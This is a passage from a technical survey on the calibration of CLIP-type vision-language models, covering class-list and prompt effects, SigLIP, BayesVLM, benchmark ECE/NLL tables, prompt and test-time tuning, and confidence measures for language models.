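The photograph and the top answer are the same in every column, but the confidence ranges from 60% to 95%. At a scale of 100, each 0.01 of similarity multiplies the odds between two classes by 2.7, so similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 give odds of 20 to 1.

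### What the scale was trained for

For a batch of $N$ photographs and their $N$ captions, CLIP's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s\,x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x_i \cdot y_j}} + \ln\frac{e^{s\,x_i \cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,x_j \cdot y_i}}\right]$$

The first logarithm gives the NLL of the right caption for a photograph, and the second gives the NLL of the right photograph for a caption. Radford and colleagues trained the scale together with the encoders, starting from about 14, and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

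Training the scale this way is much like fitting a temperature, except that the task is matching images to captions within a batch. Radford and colleagues compare each batch to a randomly created dataset with 32,768 classes and one example of each. A scale that minimises NLL on that task should give about the right confidence there, but it may not for classes such as dog, wolf and cat. Most captions in a random batch are unrelated to a given photograph, whereas a user's classes are often similar to one another. The standard scale also equals the cap, so the best value may have been higher even for the training task.

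CLIP's scoring rule also doesn't adjust for how common each class is. In training, every caption in a batch belongs to exactly one photograph. For an ideally trained model, $e^{s\,x \cdot y_k}$ is proportional to how many times as common such a photograph is with caption $k$ as it is overall. A softmax over the user's classes then gives the probabilities that would be correct if all the classes were equally common. Suppose it gives 60% to forest and 40% to pasture for a satellite image. If pasture is five times as common as forest in that region, the correct probabilities are 23% for forest and 77% for pasture.

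### Which classes are on the list

Adding a class lowers the probability of every other caption by the same fraction, and the size of that fraction depends on the class added. Adding a thousand classes with a similarity of 0.18 would lower the confidence in "dog" only from 95% to 91%, while adding "coyote" alone lowers it to 60%. If the animal is a dog, NLL is 0.05 with the original list, 0.09 with the thousand extra classes and 0.51 with "coyote".

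Changing a real class list can also affect accuracy by this much. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022), Ren, Li and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of five kinds of insect from CIFAR-100. It classified 81.2% correctly when the list contained only those five classes, but only 57.0% of the same photographs when the list also included the dataset's other 95 classes. Ren, Li and colleagues attribute such drops to small margins between the text vectors of competing classes. The effect varied a lot by subject, and photographs of flowers were hardly affected. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) cut the list to two randomly chosen classes per image, and a large CLIP model was then right at least 96.9% of the time on each of four datasets.

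Adding classes lowers both confidence and accuracy, so ECE can rise or fall depending on which drops more. An ECE or NLL measured with five insect classes is therefore a poor guide to the same model's reliability with 100 classes.

The probabilities depend on the wording of the class names as well as on the number of classes. On ImageNet, *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) found that CLIP ranked the correct class first for 64.2% of images but in the top five for 89.4%. The class names caused some of the errors in which the correct class was in the top five but not first. The name "tusker" doesn't contain the word "elephant", so it can score lower than "Asian elephant" on a photograph of a tusker. CLIP also labelled most photographs in the "balloon" class as airships. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has one class for construction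 cranes and another for the birds, and the class name alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Photographs that don't fit the list

When an object's class is not on the list, every answer is wrong, but the model may still be confident. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six image-text models on the 50,000 ImageNet test photographs. They ran each photograph once with the full class list and once with its correct class removed, and checked whether confidence could separate the correct answers in the first run from the errors in the second.

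CLIP's confidence did poorly at separating correct answers from errors on unlisted objects. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% of accepted answers were correct. Raising the threshold until 95% of accepted answers were correct kept just 3.4% of the correct ones. The test is severe, because unlisted objects outnumber correct answers and the closest relatives of each removed class stay on the list. If only one photograph in ten showed an unlisted object, the looser threshold would give about 89% instead of 46%, leaving out ordinary misclassifications. A correct answer had higher confidence than an unlisted-object error in about 80% of pairs, a figure that depends less on the mix of photographs.

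Listing every possible object doesn't solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues found that adding more classes made the models worse at both ordinary classification and rejecting unlisted objects.

Standard benchmarks leave out photographs of objects that aren't on the list of classes, so their ECE and NLL only measure reliability when the right answer is available. NLL is undefined for an unlisted object because the model gives the correct class no probability. ECE can still be calculated, with every answer for an unlisted object counted as wrong. If a model is perfectly calibrated on listed objects, and a tenth of its photographs show unlisted ones to which it gives an average confidence of 60%, including them raises its ECE from zero to 0.06.

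**Two classes mean nearly the same thing.** *Data-Efficient Language-Supervised Zero-Shot Learning with Self-Distillation* (2021) points out that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Suppose the earlier example listed the dog under two names, each with a similarity of 0.28. Each name would get 49%, even though the model gives a 97% probability that the animal is a dog. If the labels use the two names equally often and at random, the model is right about half the time, so its ECE on these photographs is close to zero. Its NLL is 0.72, compared with 0.05 when the dog had one name. No model could get below 0.69 on such photographs, because nothing in them shows which name the label uses.

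Researchers can reduce this problem by editing the names. ImageNet has one class called "maillot", defined as tights for dancers or gymnasts, and another called "maillot, tank suit", which is a swimsuit. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), CLIP's published code includes OpenAI's customised list of ImageNet class names. Two papers that report "zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet" may therefore have used different names.

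If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat, and their captions have similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 to the image, CLIP gives 73% to dog and 27% to cat, ignoring other classes. The 27% means that the cat caption matches slightly less well than the dog caption, not that a cat is probably absent. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, and if that label is "cat", both measures count the answer "dog" as an error.

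### Caption templates

The caption template affects calibration even when it hardly changes accuracy. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 80 of CLIP's published templates, such as "a sketch of a {class}" and "a photo of the large {class}". On a dataset of car models, templates with similar accuracy had noticeably different ECEs.

Small changes in prompt wording can lower one model's calibration error and raise another's. On DTD, a dataset of textures, Yoon and colleagues compared the template "a photo of a" with an average of the logits from four templates that differed only in "photo" or "picture" and "a" or "the". Averaging cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP from 9.9 points to 4.5 but raised that of a vision-transformer version from 8.5 to 13.8. Accuracy rose by about one point in both.

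Yoon and colleagues link the differences to the spread of the text vectors. For $K$ classes, they define the average text feature dispersion as the mean distance of the vectors from their centre:

$$\mathrm{ATFD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert y_k - \bar{y} \rVert, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k$$

Yoon and colleagues considered only templates within 3% of the best accuracy on each dataset. Templates whose text vectors were more spread out tended to have a lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for the ResNet-50 version and −0.76 for the vision transformer. Plots of the vectors may show why. Poorly calibrated templates, such as "the nearest shape in this image is", produced vectors that clustered by template regardless of class, while vectors from better calibrated templates, such as "this is a photo of", clustered by class. Yoon and colleagues suggest that overly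 descriptive wording keeps the text vectors away from the positions of their classes.

The correlation is strong, but its cause is less clear. Two captions whose vectors are a distance $d$ apart can differ by at most $d$ in their similarity to any photograph. Tight clustering therefore limits the model's confidence, which would suggest underconfidence. Yet Yoon and colleagues also saw clustering after test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the template to make predictions more certain. This tuning left CLIP overconfident. At a scale of 100, vectors 0.1 apart still allow a logit gap of 10, so the limit may rarely matter. Yoon and colleagues' method, C-TPT, adds a reward for spreading the caption vectors further apart during test-time prompt tuning, and it needs no labels.

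Levine and colleagues found that, for a given model, nearly the same temperature minimised ECE across different templates and across datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. This temperature was about 1.55 for one CLIP-type model and 1.35 for another, equivalent to lowering the scale from 100 to about 65 and 74 respectively. These results are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because one temperature can mostly correct a model's general overconfidence while the remaining calibration error still varies with the template.

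### SigLIP's pairwise probabilities

SigLIP, a Google model, has the same two-encoder design but a different loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, describe the change as moving from "pick the right class" to "rate this pair". For each photograph and caption separately, the model estimates the probability that they belong together:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s\,x_i \cdot y_j + b)}}$$

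The loss is the sum of $-\ln q_{ij}$ over the true pairs and $-\ln(1 - q_{ij})$ over the others, divided by the batch size. The learned bias $b$ accounts for how rare true pairs are. In a batch of 16,384 photographs, only one pair in 16,384 is true. Zhai and colleagues start the bias at −10, which gives a pair with zero similarity a probability of about one in 22,000.

These sigmoid probabilities don't have to sum to one. Adding "coyote" to the list of captions leaves the probability for "dog" unchanged, a dog and a cat in the same photograph can both score high, and an unlisted object can score low on every caption. But the probabilities depend on how often pairs matched in training. When Zhai and colleagues removed some of the false pairs from the batches, the learned bias and the logits generally rose. With ten candidate classes, one of them correct, one pair in ten is a match. That is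 a far higher rate than in training, so the sigmoid probability will tend to underestimate the chance that a label is right.

*BiCLIP* (2026) notes that researchers usually apply a softmax to SigLIP's scores over the candidate classes. The bias then cancels out because it adds the same number to every logit. Suppose the logits for dog, wolf and cat are −1, −4 and −7. The sigmoid gives the dog 27%, and the softmax gives it 95%. ECE and NLL therefore depend on which function is used, so a paper that reports them for SigLIP needs to state its choice. With the softmax, the probabilities depend on the class list, as CLIP's do.

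A sigmoid can give every class a low score, but this hasn't solved the problem of unlisted objects. In tests by Miller and colleagues, a threshold on SigLIP's sigmoid score that kept 95% of the correct answers also kept nearly as many errors as correct answers. ImageBind, a softmax model with similar accuracy, performed about as well.

### Uncertainty in the similarity itself

CLIP and SigLIP turn each input into a single vector, so a blurred photograph and a sharp one can have the same similarity to a caption. Probabilistic embeddings replace the vector with a distribution, usually a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Models such as PCME++ and ProLIP learn these distributions during training. BayesVLM, the method in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024), instead derives them from an already trained model.

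BayesVLM treats only the last layer of each encoder, a matrix of weights, as uncertain and keeps the rest fixed. It uses a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. The distribution's width depends on how sharply the training loss curves around those weights. If a small change in a weight would raise the loss a lot, the data determine that weight well and its distribution is narrow. Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 327,000 image-caption pairs. To make the calculation manageable, they treated the image and text layers as independent.

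Uncertain weights make the image vector $g$ and the caption vector $h$ uncertain too. The variance is larger for inputs whose features point in directions that were rare in the pairs used for the estimate. With means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ for each coordinate, the expected similarity is approximately

$$m = \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2)}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{h,i}^2 + \sigma_{h,i}^2)}}$$

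More variance makes the denominator larger and pulls the similarity towards zero. BayesVLM also computes a variance $v_k$ for the similarity to each caption, and then reduces each logit according to that variance before applying the softmax:

$$p_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s\,m_k}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,s^2 v_k}}\right)$$

If the expected similarities are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 and the scale is 100, the top probability is 95% when uncertainty in the similarities is ignored. It falls to 92% if each similarity has a standard deviation of 0.01, and to 77% if the standard deviation is 0.03. When the variance is the same for every caption, accounting for it has the same effect as giving each photograph its own temperature, which ordinary temperature scaling can't do.

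The top answer can change when the variances differ. If the dog's similarity of 0.28 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the wolf's similarity of 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.005, the wolf gets a slightly higher probability than the dog. Baumann and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary CLIP and ECE was lower, so such changes don't seem to have done much harm in their tests.

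BayesVLM needs no labels from the user's task, but Baumann and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to choose one setting, the weight given to the curvature estimate. The method accounts only for uncertainty about the last layers' weights. Its final step is still a softmax over the user's captions, so a missing class or a duplicated name distorts its probabilities in the same way as CLIP's.

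## What has been measured on image benchmarks

The first large calibration study to include CLIP, in 2021, found it well calibrated for its accuracy. Later studies tested many more CLIP-type models and found that calibration varies widely with the training data, although scaling by a single temperature usually removes most of the difference. Adapting CLIP to a task often worsens its calibration.

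### The first two verdicts

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* covered 180 image models from 16 families. In its main comparison, CLIP was the only family that had not been trained on ImageNet's labels. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, with 100 equal-mass bins, the study found CLIP well calibrated "given its accuracy". This means that CLIP's ECE was low for a model with its error rate, which is a weaker claim than saying its confidence matched its accuracy. The families that were best calibrated on ordinary photographs also tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones, which gave some reason to expect CLIP's good result to carry over to other data.

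Levine and colleagues reached a less favourable verdict in 2023, concluding that CLIP is generally miscalibrated without correction. They tested nine CLIP-type models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, using several caption templates and 10 equal-width bins. They then fitted one temperature per model on ImageNet, with the template "a photo of {}", and used it unchanged on the other datasets. For comparison, they fitted temperatures on each task's own labels.

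The table gives each model's average ECE in percentage points. ViT stands for vision transformer, and B, L and H mark increasing size. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of 400 million and 2 billion image-caption pairs. YFCC15M and CC12M contain 15 million and 12 million pairs.

| Image encoder | Training data | No scaling | ImageNet temperature | Task temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
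| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 26.56 | 6.18 | 3.31 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.69 | 3.06 | 1.66 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 3.88 | 2.69 | 0.80 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.65 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.85 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.67 | 2.47 | 0.88 |

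The temperature fitted on ImageNet lowered average ECE for every model, by 25% to 80%. Fitting a separate temperature for each task lowered it further, to below 1 point for six of the seven models trained on LAION, which is close to what sampling noise alone would produce on 10,000 images. A single temperature can therefore remove nearly all the measured miscalibration on one task, but the best temperature differs somewhat between tasks.

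The two ResNet-50 models were far worse than the rest. They had a different kind of image encoder and much less training data, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the gap. Levine and colleagues measured only ECE, and none of these nine models was trained on OpenAI's data.

### Differences between training sets

Training data explained much of the disagreement. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, used ECE and NLL to compare 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained on ImageNet. They tested the models on ImageNet and on six shifted sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. The CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet-trained models, and those trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were clearly worse. Models trained on OpenAI's data tended to form a separate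 group from those trained on LAION. The favourable conclusion reached in 2021 was based mainly on models trained on OpenAI's data.

Tu and colleagues' results for a single encoder, ViT-L/14, show how much the data matter. They average the figures over several ImageNet-type test sets and fit the temperature on half of the ordinary ImageNet test images.

| Training data | Accuracy | ECE (points) | ECE after scaling |
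|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data | 72% | 6 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 68% | 17 | 6 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 9 | 6 |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 11 | 4 |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 7 | 4 |
| CommonPool-XL | 72% | 3 | 4 |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered | 75% | 8 | 3 |

OpenAI's dataset and LAION-400M each have 400 million pairs, but ECE was 6 points for the model trained on OpenAI's data and 17 for the one trained on LAION-400M, so the amount of data can't explain the gap. After scaling, all seven models had an ECE between 3 and 6 points, so the training data had mostly changed how confident the models were overall. Scaling made little difference to the model trained on OpenAI's data because its overall confidence was already about right.

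Filtering the training data raised accuracy more consistently than it improved calibration. Filtering CommonPool-XL, for example, raised accuracy by 3 points but also raised ECE before scaling from 3 to 8. Tu and colleagues tested prompts on a ViT-B/16 trained on OpenAI's data and found that those written by language models gave no better calibration than OpenAI's own templates. Across the seven sets of prompts they tried, most of them written by language models, accuracy ranged from 57% to 60% and ECE from 5 to 7 points.

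The same study includes some newer designs. A large SigLIP model had 75% accuracy and an ECE of 7 points, which temperature scaling lowered to 4. The paper's summary table lists SigLIP as weak on calibration, but in these measurements it was about as well calibrated as CLIP. ViTamin, a later image encoder, was the most accurate of the large models at 79%, but its ECE was 21 points, and scaling lowered it only to 17. A temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs therefore cannot be relied on to correct the calibration of every image-text model, and users need to check the result for each new one.

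Across the larger collection, zero-shot CLIP had lower ECE and NLL than the ImageNet models after temperature scaling, on both ordinary and shifted images. More accurate models also had lower NLL after scaling, but this is weak evidence about calibration because a more accurate model usually has a lower refinement term. Comparing CLIP with other models of similar accuracy is more informative, and in that comparison CLIP followed a separate and better trend.

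### What a single temperature corrects

In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) examined why temperature scaling works so well. They tested 35 image-text models, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP, and reported ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, but not NLL. After they fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the image-text models had an average ECE of about 5 points, compared with about 15 for models trained on ImageNet. The image-text models also had lower ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

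For the ImageNet models, temperature scaling had raised the average. This can happen when a network is underconfident on ordinary photographs, as EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was, because the fitted temperature then raises its confidence on harder images too.

In the same 35-model study, Tu and colleagues varied the number of labelled images used to fit the temperature. ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 images, even on ImageNet-Sketch, where a sample that small has no images of most of the 1,000 classes. The images came from each benchmark's usual calibration set, which for ImageNet-Sketch contains ordinary photographs of the same classes. These results are averages over ten random samples, but someone with 50 labelled images has only one sample. For a model that is 70% accurate, accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so an unlucky sample can give a noticeably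 wrong temperature.

In a separate test, temperatures fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, or the 345 of DomainNet, considerably lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which have different label sets. Fitting on broad classes such as "bag" also improved calibration on narrow ones such as "backpack", and vice versa, though slightly less than fitting on matching classes. A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen prompt also worked for other prompts.

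These results suggest that most of the miscalibration is an error of scale. The model's logits are too far apart by roughly the same factor on every task, so almost any labelled images are enough to estimate it. Correcting errors that differed from class to class would take far more data. Vector scaling, which fits separate parameters for each class, needed about 5,000 images in the same study.

An experiment with artificial images supports this explanation. Tu and colleagues used GPT-3 to write descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion to turn them into images, one per class, then fitted temperatures on those images. On four groups of ImageNet-Sketch classes, average ECE fell from 17 points to 7, and the average gap between each model's mean confidence and its accuracy fell from 16.5 points to 6.4.

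ECE is larger than the gap between average confidence and accuracy if some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. Here the two figures were almost equal both before and after the temperature correction. Nearly all the original miscalibration was therefore confidence that was off in one direction throughout. The remaining error was mostly of the same kind, so a temperature was the right sort of correction, but the value used was still somewhat off. The remaining error was largest for a group of 17 kinds of living thing, where ECE was still 12 points.

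These results are more encouraging for users without labels than the general literature on recalibration would suggest. They can use a temperature fitted on ImageNet for their model, or fit one on a few dozen pictures they make of their own classes. But the evidence concerns top-label ECE, which can miss errors that differ between classes, and a temperature can't correct those errors.

### Where ECE and NLL rank methods differently

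Baumann and colleagues reported accuracy, NLL and ECE when they tested BayesVLM, their method for adding uncertainty estimates to CLIP's similarity scores. They used a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M and compared BayesVLM with plain CLIP and with CLIP after its temperature was fitted on ImageNet. The table omits accuracy for the temperature-scaled model because scaling doesn't change it. Food-101 contains dishes, Flowers-102 contains flowers, and UCF101 contains human actions.

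| Dataset | Accuracy (%), CLIP / BayesVLM | NLL, CLIP / scaled / BayesVLM | ECE (points), CLIP / scaled / BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 69.0 / 68.9 | 1.90 / 1.67 / 1.73 | 6.59 / 5.51 / 4.22 |
| Food-101 | 80.2 / 80.4 | 0.70 / 0.69 / 0.68 | 3.91 / 4.74 / 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6 / 93.6 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.20 | 1.45 / 1.88 / 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.8 / 73.6 | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.95 | 6.31 / 3.07 / 1.92 |
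| ImageNet-R | 74.5 / 74.5 | 1.07 / 1.04 / 1.03 | 5.20 / 4.80 / 1.78 |
| UCF101 | 59.8 / 61.4 | 1.59 / 1.46 / 1.44 | 11.52 / 3.61 / 3.57 |
| SUN397 | 67.2 / 67.0 | 1.16 / 1.11 / 1.12 | 8.71 / 2.67 / 2.06 |

BayesVLM beat plain CLIP on both measures on every dataset. It also had lower ECE than temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, on all seven datasets, with an average of 2.3 points against 3.8. The NLL results give little reason to prefer BayesVLM to temperature scaling, since the two averages were practically the same (1.02) and scaling was better on Flowers-102, CIFAR-100 and SUN397.

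On Food-101, temperature scaling improved NLL by 0.01 but worsened ECE by 0.8 points. A temperature that makes the top answer slightly underconfident can still lower NLL by reducing the largest losses, which come from confident wrong answers. The differences are small, and the NLL change on Food-101 is about the size of its standard error.

The disagreements are larger for test-time augmentation, which combines predictions from altered copies of each image. On UCF101, it raised accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered NLL from 1.59 to 1.50, but ECE rose slightly, from 11.52 points to 11.75. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 65.6% and NLL rose from 0.97 to 1.26, but ECE improved from 6.31 points to 5.27, so the result would look like a success if only ECE were reported.

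Baumann and colleagues also applied their formula for the expected similarity to the probabilistic model PCME++. NLL and ECE improved on all seven datasets, while accuracy hardly changed. On SUN397, ECE fell only from 26.0 to 19.4 points, so most of the miscalibration remained after accounting for uncertainty in the similarity.

### Prompt tuning

People who have some labelled images often adapt CLIP to their task. In the 84-model study, Tu and colleagues also tested 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning generally raised accuracy, but it also raised calibration error on all the test sets. Two gentler methods, LP-FT and WiSE-FT, raised ECE only slightly, and temperature scaling reversed the increase. A third method, FLYP, which continues training with the same kind of loss as CLIP, left the models overconfident even after scaling.

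Prompt tuning changes much less of the model. CoOp, an early and widely used version, replaces the words of the caption template with vectors and fits those vectors to a few labelled images, leaving the encoders unchanged. In February 2026, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* measured how prompt tuning affects calibration on 11 datasets, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder. The researchers tuned prompts on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and tested the model on both halves. Predictions for the unseen half are still zero-shot, because the tuning used no labelled examples of those classes.

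| Method | ECE, seen classes | ECE, unseen classes | Accuracy, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 | 74.3% |
| CoOp | 6.35 | 12.45 | 68.3% |
| MaPLe | 3.19 | 5.76 | 75.2% |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 3.71 | 73.7% |

CoOp raised accuracy on seen classes from 69.5% to 81.0%, which is why people use it, but it was underconfident on those classes. On unseen classes, it was less accurate than the original model and much more overconfident. Its worst results were in identifying aircraft types, where accuracy fell from 35.9% to 24.8% and ECE rose from 6.55 to 30.44 points.

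In the 2026 study, CoOp had an ECE of 1.65 points on ImageNet's seen classes, compared with 1.51 for zero-shot CLIP. On unseen classes, its ECE was 10.69, compared with 2.09 for zero-shot CLIP. The seen-class result agrees with Tu and colleagues, who reported that CoOp keeps CLIP well calibrated. They tuned and tested on the same ImageNet classes, so their test could not show the poorer calibration on unseen classes.

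KgCoOp penalises prompts that move the caption vectors away from those of hand-written templates, and it had a lower ECE on unseen classes than zero-shot CLIP. The study's own method also constrains the caption vectors, keeping their mean and covariance close to the original values during prompt tuning. It adds a term that makes the gap between the right class's logit and the highest wrong one larger and more even. With CoOp, this method lowered ECE on unseen classes from 12.45 points to 4.79. Accuracy on those classes was 69.3%, still 5 points below the original model, so unmodified CLIP is the better choice for someone who mainly expects unseen classes.

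Temperature scaling helped these tuned models much less than it helped zero-shot models. It lowered CoOp's ECE on unseen classes only to 9.45 points, and raised MaPLe's from 5.76 to 7.28. Tuning had left the models underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on unseen ones, and a single temperature cannot correct both. These results would be expected if the temperature was fitted on seen classes, because correcting the underconfidence there would increase the overconfidence on unseen classes. Some of the difference may be chance, since accuracy also varies between the scaled and unscaled results, which means they came from separate training runs.

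### Tuning at test time

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no labels. For each test image, it adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the model's prediction, which rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is correct.

Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, compared three repairs that spread the caption vectors apart during this tuning. C-TPT, by Yoon and colleagues, moves the vectors away from their common centre. O-TPT pushes each pair towards a right angle, which is impossible for all pairs when there are more classes than dimensions. A-TPT, the new method, increases the angle between each vector and its nearest neighbour. These are the averages on 11 datasets for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

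| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 55.9% | 5.61 |
| TPT | 57.7% | 11.70 |
| TPT with C-TPT | 57.8% | 6.19 |
| TPT with O-TPT | 57.5% | 5.45 |
| TPT with A-TPT | 57.5% | 2.92 |

TPT gained 1.8 points of accuracy and doubled ECE. C-TPT removed most of the added error, and A-TPT ended well below the original model. Much of A-TPT's advantage came from two datasets, DTD and EuroSAT. On EuroSAT its ECE was 2.51 points, compared with 15.10 for C-TPT. For the ViT-B/16 version, the averages were 5.13 points with C-TPT and 2.61 with A-TPT. (The averages that the paper prints for zero-shot CLIP and plain TPT with that encoder don't match its figures for the separate datasets, so the ResNet-50 comparison is safer.)

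A-TPT loses most of TPT's accuracy gain on datasets with more classes than the caption vectors have dimensions, such as ImageNet. On these datasets, TPT raised the ViT-B/16 model's accuracy from 57.9% to 59.8%, while A-TPT reached only 58.2%.

*A-TPT* and the February 2026 study both reported accuracy and calibration errors but not NLL. Their results therefore don't rule out that a repair lowers ECE partly by making confidence more uniform, and so less useful for selective prediction.

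Jiang and colleagues found that test-time adaptation raises confidence even on images where it leaves the answer unchanged. In August 2026, they proposed Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration (ZAEC), a correction that works on the output of any test-time method. It compares the entropy of the adapted probabilities with that of the original zero-shot probabilities.

If adaptation lowered the entropy for an image, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to its original value. Otherwise it does nothing. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gave 60%, 30% and 10% to three classes, with an entropy of 0.90, and adaptation changed this to 90%, 8% and 2%, with an entropy of 0.38. A temperature of about 2.4 restores the entropy and gives 63%, 23% and 13%. ZAEC never changes which class the adapted model ranks first, so it keeps any gain in accuracy.

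Jiang and colleagues tested ZAEC on five adaptation methods with ViT-B/16. TPT adjusts prompts, TPS and DPE adjust the vectors that represent the classes, TDA stores confident test images for later comparison, and DLAE adjusts the logits. The table gives averages over ImageNet and ten other datasets, with ECE in points.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, no repair | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ZAEC |
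|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 64.0% | 4.27 | – | – |
| TPT | 65.4% | 9.31 | 6.31 | 4.67 |
| TPS | 66.1% | 24.29 | 12.77 | 7.39 |
| TDA | 66.4% | 7.47 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| DPE | 69.9% | 17.24 | 7.24 | 4.50 |
| DLAE | 70.9% | 13.43 | 4.17 | 3.84 |

Every method raised both accuracy and ECE, with ECE rising by as much as 20 points. ZAEC brought the ECE of four of the five methods back to within about half a point of zero-shot CLIP's, or below it, and DLAE kept an accuracy gain of 7 points. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, ZAEC also gave each method a lower average ECE than the other repairs tested. These averages ranged from 5.6 to 8.2 points, still above zero-shot CLIP's 5.0.

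These baselines sometimes differ between papers. For zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder on EuroSAT, Jiang and colleagues report an ECE of 7.22 points and Ahamed and colleagues report 13.89, although the accuracies differ by less than a point (42.0% and 41.3%). A method with an ECE of 8 points would look worse than the baseline in the first paper but better than the baseline in the second, so comparisons are safer within a paper.

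Jiang and colleagues also report NLL for two of the methods, averaged over ImageNet and four shifted versions. With TPT, ZAEC cut ECE from 11.60 points to 5.16 but lowered NLL only from 1.67 to 1.60. With TDA, ECE fell from 9.97 to 4.88 and NLL from 1.65 to 1.61. Small changes in NLL are normal for calibration errors of this size. If a model is right 60% of the time but assigns 72% confidence, the overconfidence adds only about 0.03 nats to NLL. Most of the loss on these datasets comes from images the model can't classify well, and recalibration doesn't change that. The fall in NLL is still useful evidence, because flattening the probabilities indiscriminately would have tended to raise it.

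ZAEC uses zero-shot entropy as a guide to how uncertain the model should be, but it is sometimes a poor guide. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, zero-shot CLIP is underconfident, with an ECE of 5.07 points. DPE happened to correct this, lowering ECE to 1.69, but ZAEC restored the old uncertainty and raised ECE to 5.38. Many models trained on LAION-400M are overconfident before any adaptation, and ZAEC would probably restore that overconfidence, so such a model would probably need a fitted temperature first.

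## Which number counts as a language model's confidence

CLIP divides its probability among captions the user has listed, whereas a language model divides its probability among all possible strings of text. Several strings can give the same answer, each with its own probability, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do for a question about the capital of France. Computing ECE or NLL for the model's answers therefore requires choosing which number to treat as its confidence. Four choices are common, and they can give very different values for the same answer.

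### Four kinds of confidence

For a multiple-choice question, evaluators usually use the option letters' next-token probabilities, as in the MMLU tests of GPT-3. Some probability always goes to other tokens, such as "The", so evaluators rescale the letters to sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(j \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt. This equals a softmax over the four letters' logits. The rescaled confidence doesn't show how much probability the four letters had in total. If A has 3% and the other three letters have 1% each, the confidence in A is 50%, although 94% of the probability was on tokens that aren't options.

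When there are no options, one can use the probability of the full answer text. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, this is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to get lower products, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give both forms:

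$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\,P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}), \qquad \sqrt[T]{P(y \mid x)}$$

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling, and group the answers by meaning. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group.

Finally, a user can prompt the model to give the probability that its answer is correct. The model generates this number, called stated or verbalized confidence, as text, like the answer itself.

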